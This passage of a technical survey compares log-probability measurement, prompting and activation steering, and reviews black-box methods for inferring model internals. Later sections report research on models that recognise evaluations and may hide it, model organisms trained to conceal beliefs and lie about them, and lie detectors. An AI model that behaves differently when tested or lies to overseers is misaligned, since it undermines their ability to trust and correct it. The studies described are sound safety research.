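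Averaging over repeated calls reduces this noise, and the averages turn out to be a very sensitive sign that a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise to the weights. They then compared the average log-probabilities of the first output token over ten calls to each version. They measured performance by the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing:

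| Test | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled text | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and changed the model far less per step. The test can't identify what changed, because new server software can affect log-probabilities in the same way as new weights.

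A provider may change a model during an experiment that runs for weeks. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) for more than four months and flagged 37 likely changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change. A researcher who measures the original prompts in one month and the edited ones in the next could mistake an update for an effect of the edits. Alternating between the two kinds of prompt avoids this mistake.

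### Scores for text the model did not write

Like leave-one-out, many other experiments need the probability of a text that the researcher has fixed in advance. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(w_1 \dots w_m \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(w_t \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

An API that returns log-probabilities only for the model's own output doesn't provide most of the token probabilities needed to score other answers. Toney-Wails and Wails encountered this limit when they asked GPT-4.1 to spin a roulette wheel. If the model answers "27 Black", the API returns the probability of each token in that answer. For "32 Red", it returns at most the probability of the first token, because the model never generated a color after "32".

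Some interfaces used to provide more log-probabilities than they do now. Hu and Levy (2023) report in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before a conference accepted their paper.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, used log-probabilities to study whether AI agents act on information from sources that have no authority over the decision. They scored a fixed action, such as sending an email to a certain address, by adding up the log-odds of its tokens under several open models. A competing suggestion from a source labelled untrusted lowered the score by 1.10 on average. Labelling the source as trusted instead nearly doubled the drop, to 2.08, but the two labels led to different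 actions in only 5.4% of cases, so counting actions would have missed most of the effect. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they had to replace the score with a multiple-choice question, which distinguished high from low scores only on GPT-4o-mini.

### Reading a probability or asking for a judgment

Turning a measurement into a question is the usual way around missing log-probabilities. Hu and Levy tested how well this works for linguistic knowledge. They compared direct measurements with three kinds of prompt that ask for a judgment, on four tasks:

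| Task | Direct measurement | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Probability of "wings" after a sentence about butterflies that lacks its last word | The same probability after asking which word is most likely to come next |
| Compare two words | Probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | The same probabilities after a question that offers both words |
| Judge one sentence | Probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when asked if each is good English |
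| Compare two sentences | The same as for judging one sentence | Probabilities of "1" and "2" when asked which is better |

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The word-prediction task used 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items published after the models' training. The word comparison used 395 pairs, and the two grammar tasks used 735.

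Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best performance. There were a few exceptions, such as the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words better when instructed to. Results from direct measurement and prompting also correlated less as the task or the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Models judged grammar better when they were given both sentences together than when they were given one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model may only have failed to report it.

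Hu and Levy's comparison understates what a text-only user loses, because even in the judgment conditions they read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of sampling an answer. For the three OpenAI models, the word-prediction task also favors direct measurement, because those models learned to predict the next word in training.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, repeated the comparison of direct measurement with prompting on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. Direct measurement was still generally better for predicting words and judging grammar, but its advantage was smaller in larger models. For word prediction, the advantage also shrank over the course of OLMo-7B's training. The pattern was weaker for grammar in the Pythia and OLMo models, which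 at every size did little better than chance when asked for a judgment.

If the trend continues, asking models for judgments should work better on today's far larger models than it did on these, but neither paper tests that. Hu and Frank used only base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and neither paper includes a model that reasons before it answers. Researchers can't compare judgments with probabilities on many of the strongest current models, because the interface doesn't return the probabilities.

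Asking a model for a probability is sometimes better than measuring log-probabilities directly. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, and both gave "heads" a probability of at least 0.998, even when the prompt specified a fair coin. That figure is the probability that the model writes "heads", so a researcher who wants to know what chance the model assigns to heads on a fair coin has to ask it to state that probability.

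### Which models return log-probabilities

In their 2025 survey, Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 returned log-probabilities when asked. Azure and Fireworks returned 5 per token, xAI returned 8 and the rest returned 20. Many of the 164 serve open-weight models, for which a researcher with the hardware could compute every log-probability locally.

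Log-probabilities have become less available in newer closed models. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns log-probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't. A reply, apparently from Google, confirms that the omission is intentional for all 3.X models.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI's GPT-5 series returns log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues left the series out of their experiments because, they write, it doesn't. Users in the OpenAI forum thread did get some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, though requests for more than one or a few alternatives per token often failed with a server error. With other GPT-5 models, users can expect an error message saying that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. This fits OpenAI's instruction, mentioned earlier,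 to leave log-probabilities out of any request that uses reasoning.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 per token | Toney-Wails and Wails |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Some, with reasoning off | Users on OpenAI's forum |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | J_Kvt |
| Gemini 3.X | None | Reply to J_Kvt |
| Claude | None | Chlenski and colleagues |

Turning reasoning off makes the measurement possible, but the log-odds then describe how the model answers immediately, which may differ from how it answers after reasoning.

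## Prompting in place of steering activations

Log-probabilities let a researcher measure part of a model's final state, but not change it. When an interface doesn't accept steering vectors, researchers usually prompt the model for the behavior instead. Prompting often works better than steering for producing a behavior, but it can't show whether a direction inside the model causes that behavior.

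### Two interventions in one notation

Let $A_i$ be the activation at one layer for token $i$ of the response. Constant activation steering adds the same vector at every token:

$$A_i \;\rightarrow\; A_i + m\,s$$

where $s$ is the steering vector and $m$ is its strength.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, write prompting in the same form. Take a question $x$, a version $x'$ with an added instruction, and the response that the model gives to $x'$. Run the model on each prompt followed by that same response, and subtract the activations token by token:

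$$\Delta_i = A_i(x') - A_i(x)$$

By definition, adding $\Delta_i$ to the activations from the plain prompt gives the activations from the prompt with the instruction. So prompting is a kind of steering in which the vector can differ at every token. It matches constant steering at that layer only if every $\Delta_i$ equals $m\,s$, so all the changes must have the same direction and length.

### Producing a behavior and testing a cause

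A developer who only wants polite answers can judge prompting and steering by the answers. A researcher may instead want to know whether a particular direction in the activations makes the model polite. Steering tests this by moving the activations along that direction while the prompt stays the same. Adding "Be polite" to the prompt moves them in many directions at once. If the answers become more polite, any of those changes could be the reason, and someone with only a text interface can't check whether the activations moved along the direction being studied.

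Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used steering to answer a question of the second kind. They averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt says that the model is talking to a real user and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In all six open models they studied, the resulting direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is guessing). But it hardly predicted which answers would mention being tested, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model.

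That evidence didn't show whether the direction influences what the models write. Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models toward the evaluation side. A judge model scored the outputs for mentions of testing on a scale from 0 to 3, and the scores rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction can therefore affect what these models write about being tested, which neither the correlations nor a prompt could have shown.

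Steering is also limited as a causal test. It can show that adding a direction to the activations is enough to change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. Removing the direction is a better test of reliance. Strong steering can also disrupt the model's output. For example, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength.

### Adding examples to steering strength

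Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, make the most detailed case that prompts and steering are two ways of doing the same thing. The prompts in their account contain examples of the wanted behavior, not instructions. They describe a language model as assigning a probability $P(c)$ to a concept $c$, such as a psychopathic persona, and they propose that examples and steering add up in the log-odds of that concept:

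$$\log\frac{P(c)}{1-P(c)} = b + \gamma N^{q} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The prompt contains $N$ examples of the persona's answers, and $\gamma$ sets how much evidence they provide. The exponent $q$ is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. Steering with strength $m$ adds $a\,m$ regardless of what the prompt contains, so in Bayesian terms it changes the prior rather than adding evidence.

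The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

$$N^*(m) = \left(-\frac{b + a\,m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/q}$$

With illustrative values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$, $q=\tfrac12$ and $a=2$, the persona has a probability of about 0.25% when there are no examples and no steering. Without steering, the crossover comes at $6^2 = 36$ examples. A steering strength of 1 lowers it to $4^2 = 16$, and a strength of −1 raises it to $8^2 = 64$. The same change in strength moves the crossover by 20 examples in one direction and 28 in the other because later examples count for less.

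Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and recorded the probability of the "Yes" or "No" that matched the persona. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers. For each of five personas, they fitted the four constants to average behavior at some steering strengths and predicted the behavior at the others. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, but almost any two curves that rise from near 0 to near 1 correlate well. The crossover points are a harder test, and their predicted and measured values correlated at $r = 0.97$ in Llama, 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

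The formula holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. Beyond that range, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward one half, even when the prompt contained many examples. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength. The fit also describes averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between them.

The more important limit is that the formula describes only one output quantity. As the previous section explained, very different changes to the final state can produce the same change in log-odds, so additive log-odds don't imply similar activations. In the refusal experiments by Mishra and colleagues, adding examples changed the behavior as steering did but moved the activations further from the steered ones.

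A text-only user can't apply the full formula either. With log-probabilities, the user could estimate $b$, $\gamma$ and $q$ by varying the number of examples. But $a$ is the effect of steering, so someone has to steer the model to measure it.

### What an instruction changes inside the model

Heyman and Vandeputte measured $\Delta_i$ directly and found that its size varies greatly from token to token. When they instructed Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the instruction had strong effects at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could have either agreed or disagreed with the user's opinion, but almost no effect at other tokens. A constant vector adds the same amount at every token, so it doesn't reproduce the instruction's effect.

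They then built a form of steering that does vary, which they call prompt steering replacement (PSR):

$$A_i \;\rightarrow\; A_i + m\,\big[w \cdot A_i + k\big]_+\, s$$

As before, $[\;]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The direction $s$ is still the same at every token, but the learned vector $w$ and constant $k$ now set the strength at each token from the activation there. Training adjusts $w$, $k$ and $s$ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, using only coherent responses that followed the instruction.

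Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The table gives a judge's score, out of 100, for how strongly the responses showed each trait. They adjusted the steering strength until the responses were as coherent as those from prompting, so that a method couldn't score well with garbled text.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
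|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector from average activations, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate prompting, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate prompting, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helped a lot when the researchers steered one layer but made little difference when they steered every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute constant-strength steering to the appropriate tokens. Much of the usual gap between steering and prompting on these traits therefore comes from how researchers make the vector and how many layers they steer.

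The all-layer version of PSR also produced activations close to those from prompting. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, its activations from layer 10 onward were closer to the prompted ones than those from another instruction for the same trait. With constant steering at a single layer, the activations at that layer were further from the prompted ones than with no steering, and they became closer only in later layers.

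One direction was not enough for every instruction. On a benchmark of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B was 85.7% accurate with prompting and 71.9% accurate with the best version of PSR. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a vector for "use sections" doesn't specify how many. For the other three models, the best version of PSR was within four percentage points of prompting. Combining a prompt with single-layer PSR was more accurate than using either alone, at 83% to 93% across the four models. However, it made the text less coherent than the prompt alone did in every model, though only slightly in Gemma-2-9B.

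### How well each method controls the output

AxBench remains the standard comparison of prompting with steering. Wu and colleagues chose 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to bring the concept into answers to unrelated requests. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to place before the request. For each steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the requests, picked the best one for each concept, and tested it on the other half.

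A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any is zero. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered toward alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about drinking too much. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1) = 1.5$. A model steered toward China answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, and scored 0.

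| Method | Average AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. At layer 20, its score rose from 0.731 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.075 in the 9-billion one, while ReFT-r1's rose from 0.509 to 0.630. Prompting led at producing concepts, but at detecting whether a text contained a concept, a prompted judge had an AUROC of 0.929, below the 0.942 of the difference of average activations.

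Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench understated how well SAEs can steer because its feature labels were poor. They relabelled features by checking which ones activated on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and kept the best 50 matches per forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. In Gemma-2-9B, steered answers expressed the labelled concept almost as reliably as prompted ones, but their overall scores were still lower. The same approach failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

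Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison of feature steering with fine-tuning is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, not the new labels. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the original concepts, possibly because the labels are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the best-matched features, so their results show that some features steer well, but not that a researcher can find one for any given concept. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

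Heyman and Vandeputte's result is a stronger challenge to AxBench's ranking. On the layer-20 concepts, all-layer PSR scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, ahead of prompting on both. For this benchmark, PSR was trained on responses written by a more capable model, an advantage the prompted Gemma models didn't have. On the smaller model, PSR's answers were also less relevant to the request.

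The concepts in AxBench don't distinguish between a general tone and an exact wording. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, introduced a benchmark, SteerEval, that does. It has 72 concepts from personality, sentiment and language style, at three levels of detail. One broad goal is to express autonomy. The middle level specifies how, for example by presenting decisions as the speaker's own. The most detailed level requires particular words, such as "self-authored". The scoring works as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged here over the three domains:

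| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of average activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering worked as well as prompting on broad goals but lost most of its effect when the goal was to produce a specific phrase. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern, and the trained vector fell to about 1.0 on exact words. This is probably because a phrase has to appear once, in a suitable place, while a constant vector applies the same change at every token. An instruction can name the phrase and leave its placement to the model.

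### Steering only the first tokens

A prompt changes only the context at the start of a response, while most steering continues throughout it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) asks whether steering could also stop early. The paper begins with a single attention head, whose output is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Suppose that the last token of a prompt has weight 1 and value 2, and that an added instruction token would have weight 3 and value 6. Their total weight would be 4, and their weighted sum would be $1\times2 + 3\times6 = 20$. If steering instead changed the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 5, the head would produce the same output as it would with the added token.

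Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable steering vector exists for one attention head when the other activations are held fixed. The required vector also depends on the token that is doing the attending, because a different token would assign different weights. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch grew as that token's activation moved away from the one used to build the vector, and it tended to be larger for longer prompts. The theorem is compatible with the proof by Mishra and colleagues that almost surely no prompt reproduces steered activations exactly. Steering can imitate a prompt even when the reverse is impossible, because a vector can take any value.

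The practical method, prefix steering, adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next few. Zhu and Zhu tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and it reduced accuracy on general tests less. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box. Steering gave more control than prompting over refusing harmful requests and writing the answer without a box. Zhu and Zhu suggest that instructions not to box mathematical answers are less effective because models tend to box them.

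It is unclear how the effect of prefix steering lasts after the steering stops. In one example, the steered model began its response with "Sorry" and then refused, which could mean that the first word caused the refusal. If so, a user who could write the first word of the answer would get the same result without steering. But prefix steering also changed the format of final answers that came after long reasoning, and a single opening word seems less likely to explain that.

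### Changing the logits

Logit-level steering lies between prompting and changing activations. Some interfaces let callers add a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. This can reproduce steering of the final state exactly. If $z$ is the final state after rescaling and $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, adding a vector $\delta$ to $z$ gives

$$(z + \delta)\cdot u_t = z \cdot u_t + \delta \cdot u_t$$

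The intervention adds $\delta \cdot u_t$ to the logit of each token $t$. In the earlier example with output vectors $(1,0)$ for "Yes", $(0,1)$ for "No" and $(1,-2)$ for "Maybe", adding $\delta = (1,0)$ is the same as raising the logits of "Yes" and "Maybe" by 1.

To calculate these amounts, the caller needs the output vectors, which aren't available for closed models, and permission to adjust the whole vocabulary. Without them, the caller can still favor or suppress particular words. This helps force a choice between two answers, but a bias toward "Yes" raises the word just as much where it makes no sense. Such a bias also can't imitate steering in a middle layer, because later layers can respond to that change differently in each context.

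### Telling a model that it is deployed

Models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test, so testers want to know how a model would act if it treated the situation as real. They can state in the prompt that the situation is real, or steer the model's activations along the direction that separates evaluation from deployment. In 2025, Hua and colleagues studied steering with a model organism that writes type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering toward deployment reduced the type hints.

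Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, compared the two options on a new model organism. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional series of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol, so the rate of § shows how often the model treats a prompt as a test.

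Donnelly and colleagues steered with the direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs of prompts, at strengths that did not reduce performance. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol. In every column, the system prompt identifies the model as one of the fictional series.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told "evaluation" | Steered to evaluation | Told "deployed" | Steered to deployment | Told "not an evaluation" |
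|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 70.8 | 56.4 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Overall, prompts had a larger effect than steering. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the symbol's rate more than steering did on 12 of 14 datasets, and telling it that this was not an evaluation brought the rate below 1% on all of them. But telling the model that it was deployed, the most obvious substitute for steering toward deployment, had less effect than steering on every dataset and barely reduced the rate on MMLU.

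Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so telling the model it is deployed doesn't rule out a test. A tester who tried only the "deployed" prompt might conclude that prompts can't change this behavior, when the problem was that prompt's wording.

Prompting may also work better on this organism than it would on other models. The organism's training documents tie the symbol to evaluation, so a prompt containing "not an evaluation" tells the model that the condition for the symbol is absent. The model may be applying the rule to the prompt's wording rather than changing its assessment of the situation. A production model has no such rule, and the behavior that testers care about, such as honesty, is much less closely tied to the word "evaluation".

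### What a model can do with an instruction

An instruction is part of the text that the model processes, so its effect depends on the rest of that text. If a prompt says "You are deployed" but also contains an exam question with four lettered options, the model can still treat it as a test. The statement itself can make this more likely, since real users rarely announce that they aren't testing anything. A model may also refuse an instruction to answer harmful requests, whereas removing the refusal direction from its activations, as in the experiments described earlier, ended nearly all refusals.

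The model's text may not show whether it accepted the statement. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A model that stops mentioning tests after an instruction may still recognize them.

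Models can be trained to detect steering, even though it adds no text for them to doubt. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts that weren't in the training data, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model reported a vector when none had been added. Before this training, detection rates were between 0% and 8.1%.

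The detectors worked mainly on vectors similar to those used in training. In Gemma 2 9B, they detected vectors from other methods at rates of 64% to 96% when the cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% when it was below 0.3. They also missed most weak steering.

Detecting the vector did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase comes from the trained models' greater fluency, because strong steering made the original models produce garbled text that didn't count as the intended answer. The training also weakened the models' safeguards. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the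 training and 23% after.

These results show that a model can learn to detect steering, but they don't show that deployed models do. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite earlier tests in which production Claude models detected injected vectors unreliably. They also cite a study of open models in which the final layers suppressed internal signs of detection, so a model may detect steering without reporting it.

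## Inferring internal features from behavior

A prompt can change a model's behavior without showing which internal feature is responsible. To infer features from behavior, researchers would train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations if they had internal access. Without it, they ask the model further questions, have another model judge its text, or compute a different model's features on that text.

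### Three claims about a feature

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model organism to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form of "I went", although nothing in the request indicated the user's gender. A researcher could make three claims about this translation:

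1. The text treats the user as a woman.
2. The model represents the user as a woman, so some pattern in its activations stands for that.
3. This representation caused the feminine form, so removing it would change the translation.

A model's behavior gives only indirect evidence about its internal features. A prompt affects the output only through the activations, so if changing the stated gender in a prompt reliably changes the answer, the activations must carry some information about gender. That doesn't show where the information is, or whether the model uses the same feature in other contexts.

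The second claim is harder to establish for the organism, because its assumption comes from training rather than from a prompt. It might only have learned to write feminine endings. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested their male and female versions on new kinds of questions where the user's gender matters. The organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B applied the trained gender in 78% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. The more varied the tasks, the less likely a model is to have learned a separate habit for each one. A shared representation is a simpler explanation of the results, but it is still an inference.

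Testing the third claim requires changing the activations, as does any test of whether a direction causes a behavior. A researcher with internal access can remove a candidate direction and rerun the translation.

### Predicting correctness from follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, introduced QueRE, which uses a model's replies to follow-up questions to predict whether its first answer was correct. It works as follows:

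1. Ask the target model a question $x$ and record its answer $a$ at temperature 0.
2. Append a follow-up question $q_j$, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and record the probability of "yes" out of the total for "yes" and "no":

$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

3. Repeat this for about 50 follow-up questions, most of them written by GPT-4, starting from the same answer each time.
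4. Add the model's stated confidence before and after it sees its answer. If the question has a fixed set of answers, add their probabilities too.
5. Using questions with known answers, train a linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether $a$ is correct.

If an interface doesn't return probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them. In a simulation with GPT-3.5, this lowered performance by less than two points.

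Sam and colleagues compared QueRE with a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden state at the last token. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a classifier ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one:

| Task | Hidden state, Llama 3 8B | QueRE, Llama 3 8B | Hidden state, Llama 3 70B | QueRE, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-ended) | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
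| SQuAD (open-ended) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

On open-ended questions, QueRE far outperformed a classifier that uses the model's hidden state at a single token, but it did far worse on hate speech. Outputs can't contain information that the activations behind them lack, so QueRE's wins must come from other differences between the methods. QueRE runs the model about 50 more times on the question and answer, and the hidden-state classifier has thousands of weights to fit, which makes overfitting more likely. The comparison therefore doesn't show that activations are less informative than answers.

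QueRE's lead on open-ended questions nearly disappeared on closed models. On Natural Questions, it scored 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement did about as well, scoring 0.67 for GPT-3.5 and 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. QueRE was more useful for mathematics and programming. For GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.73 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.79 on one set of programming problems, where no other method exceeded 0.57.

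None of this identifies an internal feature. When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, the classifier usually did worse but still predicted correctness. The probability of "yes" after "Are your responses free from bias?" therefore can't be taken as a measurement of bias, even if it helps the classifier. The replies also carry much information unrelated to correctness. A classifier could use them to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit versions of Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.97. Sam and colleagues treat the replies as abstract inputs to a predictor, not as explanations.

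The model's stated confidence is the closest thing to an interpretable signal. For Llama 3 70B, a QueRE classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 0.79 on SQuAD, while the hidden-state classifier did no better than chance. The single question about confidence after answering scored 0.78, so the other questions added almost nothing. They added more when the classifier was trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, where QueRE scored 0.90 and the single question scored 0.80.

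QueRE supports a weak form of the second claim. Each probability of "yes" depends on the model's final state after a follow-up question, so those states must contain information about whether the answer was correct. That information could come from uncertainty, the difficulty of the question, or a mistake that the model detects only when it processes the answer again.

### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

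Lies are harder to study than errors because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false.

In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a black-box lie detector that, like QueRE, relies on follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues describe the method as asking the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, recording the log-odds of "yes" over "no" for each, and training a logistic classifier on the results. It can work only if a model answers these questions differently after lying than after telling the truth. Pacchiardi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. The classifier's weights show which answers are associated with lying, but not why.

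Cooney and colleagues compared this classifier with three other detectors. A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, looked for lies in the written reasoning and the answer. The Apollo probe used activations from the answer itself. The Did-You-Lie probe used the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question of whether it lied.

The first test covered prompted lying in 31 open models, which ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave the model a system prompt that encouraged either lying or honesty. The second test used 13 models trained to hide a belief or habit, such as an assumption about the user's gender. These models state what they are hiding in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers.

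| Detector | What it needs | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Log-probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Judge | Written reasoning | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge's score on prompted lies is the average across the organisms' two base models.

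The judge's lead on trained lies is partly due to how the test responses were selected. Cooney and colleagues wanted to be sure that the model organisms held the beliefs they denied, so they discarded any response whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. This favors the judge, which reads that reasoning. A model that lied without writing down its reasons would be much harder for the judge to catch.

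On four models that don't write out reasoning, the judge did little better than guessing even on prompted lies, scoring 0.52 to 0.60. The unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.77 to 0.84 on the same models. But the classifier needs an immediate "yes" or "no", so Cooney and colleagues couldn't train it on three models whose reasoning can't be turned off. Reasoning also can't be turned off in several of the strongest closed models.

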